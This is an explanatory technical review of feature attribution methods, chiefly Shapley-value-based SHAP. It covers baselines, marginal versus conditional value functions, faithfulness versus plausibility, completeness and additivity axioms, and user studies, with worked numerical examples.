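# Faithfulness of feature attributions to model behaviour and to domain facts

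## What feature attributions are and what it means for one to be faithful

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's prediction by scoring the parts of its input. If a model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease, an attribution method gives each recorded fact about the patient a score, which is positive if that fact raised the estimate and negative if it lowered it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) count SHAP, the best-known attribution method, among the most widely used explanation algorithms. They list debugging, medicine and detecting discrimination among the uses of explanation algorithms in general.

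A trained model is a function f whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit past examples. It takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x), often a probability. The target is what the model is meant to predict, such as whether a patient really has heart disease. Each separate part of x is a feature, such as a patient's age (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*) or a single pixel in a photograph. An attribution is the score that a method gives one feature for its part in one prediction. This score is "local" because it concerns a single case. Averaging the sizes of such scores over many predictions produces a "global" ranking of features.

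Every attribution also needs a baseline, a reference input (or distribution of inputs) with which to compare the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to the way people assign blame, which involves imagining the case without the supposed cause. They suggest an all-black image as the baseline for a network that recognises objects. SHAP usually starts from the model's average output over a set of background data.

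### The main methods

The simplest scores come from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly, and practitioners often multiply it by the feature's value. The gradient only describes how the model behaves very near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline of x = 0.

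Integrated Gradients averages the gradient with respect to each feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value between the two.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the scores.

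SHAP is a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. Image heatmaps are a way to display the results of any attribution method, with each pixel or patch coloured by its score.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players who contributed unequally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the rule to machine learning around 2009 and 2010, treating features as the players and the prediction as the proceeds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recounts that Štrumbelj and Kononenko also proposed sampling, because the number of feature subsets grows too fast to try them all. Lundberg and Lee (2017) then showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of one form, a constant plus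 one term per feature. They proved that within that form, only Shapley values meet three conditions they thought desirable, and they named the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

The rule requires a value function v, which gives the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. Methods differ in how they fill in the unknown features. Marginal SHAP takes their values from background data regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP uses values that are likely given the known features. The simplest option, which is enough for an example, is to set each unknown feature to its value in a single baseline input.

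For a model with d features, which together form the set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i. The difference on the right is the feature's marginal contribution, the amount by which the output changes when i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is the feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which one could add the features.

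Take the model f = 2·x1 + x1·x2, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1).

| Known features | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | 3 |

The two features can be added in either order. If x1 comes first, it adds 2, and x2 then adds 1. If x2 comes first, it adds nothing, and x1 then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of 2.5 and x2 a score of 0.5. These sum to 3, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

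Integrated Gradients returns the same scores as the Shapley rule here, but the two methods differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). They calculate that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the feature that determines the minimum, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

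The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the rule. In the worked example, moving the baseline to (1, 0) gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, because x1 no longer differs from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey make the same change for the product x1·x2 alone and conclude that both sets of scores are valid, but for different comparisons.

Exact calculation requires the value of every subset of features, and 20 features have about a million subsets. With more features than that, most software either estimates the result by sampling or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP, which is for models built from decision trees, is a common example of the second approach.

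### Shapley's axioms and the two meanings of additivity

Shapley's rule owes much of its reputation to a theorem: for a given value function, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms.

- Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither, they receive the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the value of any set receives zero.
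- Completeness, also known as efficiency or local accuracy: the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline output.
- Additivity, also known as linearity: the scores for the sum of two games equal the sum of the scores for each game.

In the worked example, the axioms allow only one set of attributions. Split f into 2·x1 and x1·x2. In the first part, x2 is a null player and gets 0, so by completeness x1 gets 2. In the second part, the two features play identical roles, so by symmetry each gets half of the total of 1. By additivity, x1 then gets 2 + 0.5 and x2 gets 0 + 0.5. The general proof works the same way, splitting any value function into pieces that are each nonzero only when every feature in a particular group is present.

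Writers on explanation also use "additive" to mean completeness, which causes confusion. The "Additive" in SHAP's name refers to adding up the scores to recover a prediction, whereas Shapley's additivity axiom concerns what happens to the scores when one adds two games, or two models, together.

A method can satisfy either the additivity axiom or completeness without satisfying the other. In the worked example, multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives scores of 3 and 1. This method satisfies the additivity axiom because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, but the scores total 4, and completeness requires 3. A crude rule that gives the entire difference to the feature with the largest Shapley value, and splits it evenly in a tie, satisfies completeness by construction. It breaks the additivity axiom because it scores f as 3 and 0, while its scores for the two parts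 of f sum to 2.5 and 0.5. Neither property implies that the model itself is a sum of separate effects. The model f contains a product, which Shapley's rule still divides between the features.

### Four claims that a score may seem to support

Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model for chronic heart disease with a 43-year-old patient. The SHAP value for the patient's age is −0.22. A reader could interpret that number in at least four ways, and each would need different evidence.

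| Subject of the claim | The claim about age | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's computation | Being 43 lowered this output relative to the baseline | The model's outputs on other inputs |
| Statistical association | People of about 43 have heart disease less often than others | Recorded ages and diagnoses |
| Causation | Growing older raises the risk of heart disease | An experiment, or data plus causal assumptions |
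| Fairness | The model treats age groups fairly | A standard of fairness, and the model's results for each group |

The Shapley formula bears directly on only the first claim, because it uses the model, the input and some reference data, but not the true diagnoses. Shapley values are therefore just as exact for a model trained on wrongly labelled records as for a good model. Even the first claim is narrower than it looks, because a Shapley value is an average over the orders in which features are added and need not equal the effect of changing one feature. In the worked example, x1 scores 2.5, but resetting it to 0 lowers the output by 3.

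A model may ignore a feature that is strongly associated with the target because a correlated feature already carries the same information. An attribution score can still reflect the association of a feature the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit. Conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with features that the model does use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues regard both results as meaningful, the first for someone studying the model and the second for someone studying the data.

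Attribution scores are even further from measuring causation. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) generated data from five small causal diagrams and compared TreeSHAP scores with the effect of changing each feature. A feature caused by the target got a high score, even though changing it would not affect the target. In a model of heart disease, a record of visits to a cardiologist would be such a feature, because it predicts the disease well but cancelling the visits would not cure it. A real cause got a low score when its whole effect ran through a second feature, because the model could get all the information it needed from the second one. A doctor who ranked treatments by score would therefore place some ineffective treatments too high and some effective ones too low.

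Fairness depends on how a model's decisions or errors compare across groups, and a score for one person's prediction contains no such comparison. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) built a toy system that recommends applicants to a removal firm solely because they are men. In their data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP assigned 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability, as though the system used both equally. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the value function rather than the model's formula, and lifting ability affects the value function by revealing that the applicant is a man. Marginal SHAP assigned 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting ability, which correctly describes the model. But a score of zero for sex would not show that a different model was fair, because other features can stand in for a protected attribute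 that the developer has removed.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which belongs to the first of these claims, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes it as how convincing people find the explanation.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that an explanation can be faithful to a model but wrong about the domain. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. LIME's explanation of one mistake highlighted the snow, which was faithful to the classifier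 but wrong as an account of how to recognise a wolf. A heatmap highlighting the animal's muzzle and ears would have been plausible but unfaithful. Of 27 graduate students who first saw only the predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw the explanations, 25 mentioned snow and 3 still trusted the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg think the reverse case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it. They also argue that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one.

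An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, the help that an explanation gives users with their task, as a third quality. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to what drove the model's output.

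For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful explanation must match the model's true reasoning process. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients cannot reveal that process, because they depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores from these methods, however differently they work inside. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan make this a requirement, which they call implementation invariance. For such methods, "the model's behaviour" has to mean its outputs over a range of inputs, and an auditor who wants to know about the internal mechanism needs other tools.

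Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so there is nearly always some input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. On this view, LIME might work well for a film-review classifier but badly for a question-answering system, and a developer who calls an attribution faithful should say for which model, on which inputs and to within what error.

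## Choosing what happens to the features left out

The Shapley formula needs a value v(S) for every subset S of features, but a trained model accepts only complete inputs. A heart disease model that takes age, blood pressure and cholesterol cannot run on age alone. The model's Shapley values are therefore undefined until someone chooses what to put in place of the missing values. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not determine this choice, because it assumes that v has already been chosen. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reviewed the published ways of defining v for a model and found that they give very different scores. In their view, this makes the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation.

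### Three value functions

Let S be the set of known features and R the rest, so that the input x splits into xₛ and xᵣ. With a single baseline input b, as in the first worked example, the value function is

v(S) = f(xₛ, bᵣ).

Marginal SHAP averages the output over many background rows X, which supply the missing values:

v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)].

Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that share the known values:

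v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ].

Suppose only a patient's age, 43, is known. Marginal SHAP combines that age with the blood pressures of patients of all ages, while conditional SHAP combines it with the blood pressures of 43-year-olds. When no feature is known, both give the model's average output, so they share a baseline and divide the same total among the features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions otherwise agree only when the features are independent.

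Writers agree more on the formulas than on what to call them. Many call the marginal form "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for a different method, which fills in missing features according to a causal diagram of the data.

### One prediction with two sets of scores

The model f = x1 returns its first input and ignores its second. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. In the case being explained, both features equal 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the scores must sum to 1.

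For two such features, the expected value of one given the other is the correlation times the other's value. Learning that x2 = 1 therefore raises the expected value of x1 from 0 to 0.8.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal value function, x1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x2 always adds 0, so the scores are (1, 0). Under the conditional value function, x1 adds 1 if it comes first, and x2 then adds 0. If x2 comes first, x2 adds 0.8 and x1 adds the remaining 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives (0.6, 0.4).

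Both answers are complete, but conditional SHAP credits a feature that the model never reads, as it did with body mass index. In a second case, where x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output equals the baseline and marginal SHAP gives (0, 0). Conditional SHAP gives (−0.4, 0.4), because the high x2 raises the expected output and the actual x1 brings it back down. Marginal scores show how the output changes as someone changes the model's inputs, while conditional scores show how an observer's expectation of the output changes as they learn more about the case.

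### What to compare the case with

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that researchers have put most of their effort into calculating Shapley values and too little into defining the baseline. An input of all zeros is a common default, but it can mislead because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary, as Chen, Covert and colleagues show in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for men and codes men as 1 and women as 0. With a baseline of zeros, sex scores 2 for a man and 0 for a woman. If the developer swaps the codes and adjusts the model to match, every prediction stays the same, but sex now scores 0 for a man and −2 for a woman. Using each feature's mean as the baseline removes this dependence on coding.

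Averaging over a population avoids the need to pick one reference input. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, consider the average output easier to interpret than the output for an arbitrary reference. The analyst must still choose the population. A rejected loan applicant could ask how their application differs from the average application or from the average approved one, and the two comparisons may give different scores.

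Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For a rejected applicant, they suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant could act on. Readers need to know about this choice, because a zero for age would not mean that the model ignores age.

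### The case for marginal SHAP

The dispute goes back to a mismatch between the definition and the estimator in the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, which are hard to compute. Their general-purpose estimator, KernelSHAP, assumes the features are independent and so computes marginal expectations instead.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the SHAP software was right to use the marginal formula instead of the conditional one in SHAP's theory. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional formula. They distinguish a person's features from the numbers typed into the model. A person's age may affect their blood pressure, or a third factor may affect both, but the typed numbers are the only causes of the model's output, and changing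 one doesn't change the others. To find the effect of setting some inputs, one should therefore fix them and draw the rest from their usual joint distribution, as the marginal formula does. One can do this without knowing how the features affect one another in the world.

Janzing and colleagues' simplest example uses the same model, f = x1, with two yes-or-no features that are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average, and conditional SHAP splits that 0.5 evenly between them, as it did with sex and lifting ability at the removal firm. Janzing and colleagues think any method that gives x2 a nonzero score has failed, because f does not depend on x2.

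### The case against impossible inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue instead that v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. The conditional expectation has the smallest expected squared error of any such estimate. Features in real data are rarely independent, so Aas et al. regard KernelSHAP's assumption of independence as an error that can make an explanation completely wrong.

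The marginal formula also runs the model on combinations of feature values that do not occur. In the worked example, x2 = −2 is not especially rare by itself, but among cases with x1 = 1, x2 averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations from that mean. Marginal SHAP still includes such pairs. This does not affect the model f = x1, but a flexible model has had no training data in that region, so its outputs there may be arbitrary. In a medical model, the equivalent might be a pregnant man or a toddler with a long smoking history. A single baseline has the same weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a black baseline image makes the model classify patchworks of black and real pixels. Tests that delete features to check an explanation also have this problem.

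Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, side with Aas and colleagues. They showed that a developer can rewrite a model in terms of other, correlated features without changing its output on any realistic case, as Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*. This can change the marginal scores greatly while the conditional ones stay close. For example, if the features x1 and x2 are always equal, the models f = x1 and g = x2 agree on every case that can occur. When both features are 1, marginal SHAP gives (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g, whereas conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. The difference between f and g matters to an engineer who might feed the model unusual inputs, but the marginal scores depend on behaviour that is irrelevant to someone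 who only applies the model to real patients.

Simulations cannot settle which definition is right, because each side measures error against its own. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Marginal SHAP therefore came out closer. Aas and colleagues took the conditional values as the truth. In their linear test with three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP did worse than all their conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These experiments do show how well software estimates a quantity the user has already chosen.

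### The difficulty of estimating conditional values

Conditional SHAP is hard to estimate in practice because it requires the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones, and no dataset contains enough matching cases. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that using only exact matches from the training data can give every feature the same score. This happens when no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements. Fixing any one feature then leaves only that patient, so whichever feature comes first gets the entire difference from the average prediction, and averaging over all orders makes the scores equal.

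They tested this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, using a linear model that relied on only three. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero scores to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features had identical scores. Counting near matches as matches helped, but the scores then depended on how close a match had to be, and they found no clear way to choose that threshold.

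Aas and colleagues offer several workarounds. The simplest treats the features as jointly normal, in which case the expected values of the missing features are

E[Xᵣ | Xₛ = xₛ] = μᵣ + Σᵣₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ (xₛ − μₛ),

where μ holds the feature means and Σ their variances and covariances. In words, each missing feature starts at its mean and moves according to how far the known features are from theirs. Another method gives more weight to background cases that resemble the one to explain. It worked well when only a few features were known, but assuming normality, or a related form of dependence, worked better when many were. A conditional SHAP score thus depends on a second model, the one for the data, which may itself be wrong. Correlation also slows down sampling estimates of the conditional scores, which affects their stability.

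### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen and colleagues call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data". They see a use for both, depending on the purpose, and ran one experiment in support of each.

For the first, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by either marginal or conditional SHAP and set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model of this kind a feature's marginal score is the change in the model's output when that feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that conditional SHAP can lead an applicant to change features that have no effect on the decision. It is weaker evidence about real applicants, who may be unable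 to change one feature without changing others.

The second experiment used gene activity from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, generated an artificial drug response from those 40 plus noise, and fitted a lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and then using marginal SHAP worked about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

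Ter-Minassian and colleagues think both slogans are overstated. Marginal scores depend on the data as well as the model. In their example, a model adds a cholesterol measure to a blood sugar measure, and these average 0.5 and 1.5 across the cohort. A patient with 0 on both gets scores of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, although the model treats the two measures identically. Janzing and colleagues had already defended this kind of result, arguing that the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output. Conditional scores cannot recover a real relationship in the data that the model has missed.

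An analyst who cannot run the model cannot choose what happens to the features left out. *ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions from a table of inputs and predictions, without running the model. If x1 and x2 always match, the table is the same for f = x1 and g = x2, so Fonseca and Stoyanovich aim for scores that are true to the data. These scores are estimates of which attributions are likely given the table, and an auditor should not present them as a finding about how a particular company's model works.

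### The clinical question behind each choice

Ter-Minassian and colleagues argue that the conflicting versions of SHAP answer different questions, and that users run into problems when they don't say which one they mean. They are replying to critics who took the conflict as a sign that Shapley values are too unstable for medicine. Their paper covers the last three rows of the table below. The first row applies the same reasoning to a single baseline.

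| Missing features come from | Question about a patient's blood pressure |
|---|---|
| One reference patient | How much of the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the reference patient's is due to blood pressure? |
| The whole cohort (marginal) | If we gave a random patient this patient's blood pressure, after already copying over a random set of the other features, how much would the predicted risk change on average? |
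| Similar patients (conditional) | Take patients who match this one on a random set of features. How much does their average predicted risk change if they must also match on blood pressure? |
| A causal diagram | How much does blood pressure affect the prediction when everything that it influences is free to respond? |

Ter-Minassian and colleagues take a second reading of the conditional row from Covert and colleagues. For some well-fitted models, the conditional score approximates how much the prediction would change if a developer added the feature and retrained the model, averaged over the sets of features already in use.

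The causal row matters when a clinician has to justify a decision, because the justification will usually refer to causes. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) calculated the causal scores for linear models with two features. If the features are correlated only because of a common cause, the causal scores equal the marginal ones, which are (1, 0) in the worked example. If instead x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.8 on average, and the causal scores are (0.6, 0.4). The data look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs outside knowledge to draw the causal diagram. Ter-Minassian and colleagues warn that a wrong diagram can produce a false explanation, and they advise against this method where medical knowledge is too limited.

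### Whether the choice matters to users

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) reports a study of how people work with eight versions of SHAP. These include versions that replace missing features with zeros or with means, the marginal and conditional forms, and a "joint-marginal" form that draws each missing feature separately and so breaks every correlation. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud.

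Each participant saw a risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences describing those features. The layout never changed, and participants did not know which version they were seeing. They marked each case as a risk or not, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

No version reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those in the control condition, with standard errors of about 0.14 to 0.23, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Confidence rose with two of the versions. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times the control level with conditional SHAP and 1.49 times with the mean baseline. Marginal SHAP showed no clear difference, at 1.11 times. Oliveira e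 Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, where people rely on a system more than its performance warrants.

Participants found the joint-marginal version clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average, and the zero baseline most confusing, at 0.57 times. The joint-marginal version is also among those that use impossible inputs most, and participants' preference for it is not evidence that its scores are right. The result for conditional SHAP needs some caution because a neural network approximated all the scores to keep the comparison fast and even. Its top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP, compared with 80% for marginal SHAP, so participants may have been reacting partly to approximation errors.

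### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the question in one sentence that names the prediction and the comparison. "Why is this patient's predicted risk higher than the clinic's average?" will do, whereas "Which features matter?" leaves both open.
2. Pick the baseline and value function that match it. Use a single baseline for a comparison with one particular case, and marginal SHAP for how the model responds to its inputs, after checking that it behaves sensibly on unusual combinations. Use conditional SHAP for what the known facts would lead someone to expect of the prediction, and accept that unused features may receive credit. A question about changes in the world needs a causal diagram.
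3. Report both choices next to the scores, along with the background population and, for conditional SHAP, the method of estimation. The name of the software is not enough: Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP has one mode that uses background data and another that follows the training data through the trees, and the two disagree when features are correlated. A sufficient note would be "marginal SHAP, compared with all adults seen at this clinic in 2025".

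## What follows when attributions add up to the prediction

Exact SHAP scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, whichever baseline and value function an analyst picks. Charts usually show this as a row of bars leading from the average output to the prediction. Readers can easily take the exact total as evidence that the individual scores are right.

### How little completeness rules out

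Completeness is a single equation, so for a model with 20 features, someone could make up 19 of the scores and choose the twentieth to give the correct sum. They could also make up all the scores and rescale them. In the worked example f = 2·x1 + x1·x2, the scores must sum to 3. Dividing two arbitrary numbers, 7 and 14, by 7 gives scores of 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. These scores are complete, but they rank x2 first, even though changing x2 alone from the baseline has no effect on the output.

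Sarpong and Commey note that when a prediction differs from the baseline output, completeness implies only that at least one feature has a nonzero score. Integrated Gradients meets a completeness condition, as do layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass credit backwards through a neural network. The three methods can still divide the same total differently among the features.

Scores can add up to the prediction and still be poorly estimated. KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs for a sample of feature subsets, and constrains the regression to satisfy completeness. The scores therefore sum correctly even when the sample is too small to estimate them accurately. Checking the total is still useful because a wrong total from a method that should be complete reveals a bug. Completeness also puts the scores in the same units as the prediction, such as percentage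 points of risk.

Because the total is fixed, adding a feature to the list can change the scores of the others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that conditional SHAP does this even when the new feature is an exact copy of an old one. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average zero and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The output is 1, but knowing only one of the features leaves the expected output at 0, so A and B score 1/2 each. Now add a feature C that always equals B. The predictions stay the same, but A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. This is because SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be revealed. In each order, all the credit goes to the feature that first makes both factors known, and A does that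 in four of the six orders. Both sets of scores add up to the prediction, and the model's predictions give no reason to prefer either set.

### What the full set of axioms adds

Together, Shapley's four axioms rule out all the made-up lists of scores. Two analysts who use the same features and value function, and who calculate exactly, must get the same Shapley values. An analyst therefore can't adjust individual scores to suit a preferred story, but can still change the value function or the list of features.

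Covert and colleagues point out that several simpler scores also satisfy symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, so completeness distinguishes the Shapley value from them. One is the leave-one-out score, the drop in output when a single feature is removed. Another is the Banzhaf value, which weights every subset of the other features equally, whereas the Shapley value weights every order equally. In a model that multiplies three features, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0, a feature adds to the output only when the other two are already present.

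| Rule | Score of each feature | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1 |

An advantage of the Banzhaf value is that if a developer merges two features into one, the merged feature's score equals the sum of the two old scores, which is 1/2 here. Under the Shapley rule the merged feature also scores 1/2, but the two separate features scored 2/3 in total. Covert and colleagues think the better property may depend on the use. Dividing up a prediction requires completeness, but an analyst who wants to know what happens when one feature goes missing can read that directly from the leave-one-out score, even though these scores don't add up to the prediction.

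Other axioms lead to the same formula. In 1985 the game theorist Peyton Young replaced additivity with strong monotonicity, which requires a player's score to be at least as large in one game as in another whenever all of the player's marginal contributions are. Young proved that only the Shapley value combines this property with symmetry and completeness. Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness theorem for SHAP on this result, calling the property "consistency", and stated that it makes a separate symmetry condition unnecessary.

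*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves that statement with a counterexample. It adds the features in one fixed order and scores each by how much it changes the output when added. These scores are complete and consistent, and missing features get zero, so they meet all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. But if either of two features alone gives an output of 1, and both together give 3, the first one added gets 1 and the other gets 2, although the two are interchangeable. Scores other than the Shapley values can therefore meet the three conditions, and the theorem needs symmetry as a fourth. Van Batenburg also corrects the formula that Lundberg and Lee printed with the theorem, because its scores can add up to the wrong total. The corrected version applies the usual Shapley formula to only the features that are present.

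Even the repaired theorem shows only that anyone who wants these properties must use this formula, not that an explanation needs these properties. For example, with marginal SHAP, the null-player axiom guarantees that a feature the model ignores will score zero. Users tend to infer the converse, that the model ignores any feature that scores zero, but no axiom supports that inference.

### The case against additivity

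Kumar and colleagues object most to the additivity axiom. They think adding two games together isn't especially meaningful, and they quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook. The axiom makes the Shapley value unique, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it also favours one kind of model.

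Attributions that add up to the prediction best suit models whose features act separately. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, which most people would accept as the feature's contribution.

Products are harder to interpret. Suppose a model multiplies independent features that each average zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With x1 = 1 and x2 = 10, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5, but raising x1 by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising x2 by 1 would add 1.

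An equal split is defensible as a way to divide credit, because setting either feature to its average of zero would reduce the output to zero. The objection is much stronger if the reader wants to know which change would matter most, which is the use Kumar and colleagues have in mind.

Kumar and colleagues compare the Shapley value with a rule that drops additivity but keeps the other axioms. The rule gives null players zero and splits the total equally among the other features. For the linear model 5·x1 + x2, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, it gives 3 and 3, whereas the Shapley values are 5 and 1. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for meaningful scores in a case like this. But they object that, for anyone interested in the effects of changes, Shapley values are as uninformative about products of features as the equal split is about linear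 models.

Young's theorem weakens the critique's objection about motivation, since someone who finds additivity arbitrary can derive the Shapley value from monotonicity instead. It doesn't resolve the problem in the product example, because both sets of axioms give the same scores.

### Where additivity earns its place

Machine learning often adds models together, though adding games is unusual in economics. A random forest averages many decision trees, and a boosted model sums them. Additivity lets software explain each tree separately and combine the results, which is partly why TreeSHAP is fast. It also means that a marginal SHAP score against 100 background patients is the average of 100 scores, each against one patient. When the average is small, an analyst can check whether large scores of opposite sign cancel out.

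Additivity is also valuable when the model is a generalised additive model, a sum of separate curves with one curve per feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d).

When a model's prediction is a sum of curves, one per feature, marginal SHAP gives each feature the height of its curve at xᵢ minus the curve's average height, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* For example, the values of other features do not affect the SHAP score for age.

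Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, take almost the opposite position to Kumar and colleagues. They keep linearity, which means additivity plus the rule that multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant. They drop completeness and a version of the null-player axiom as too restrictive. If a model depends on a single feature, the two dropped properties alone determine its scores. That feature must receive f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline, and the others must receive zero.

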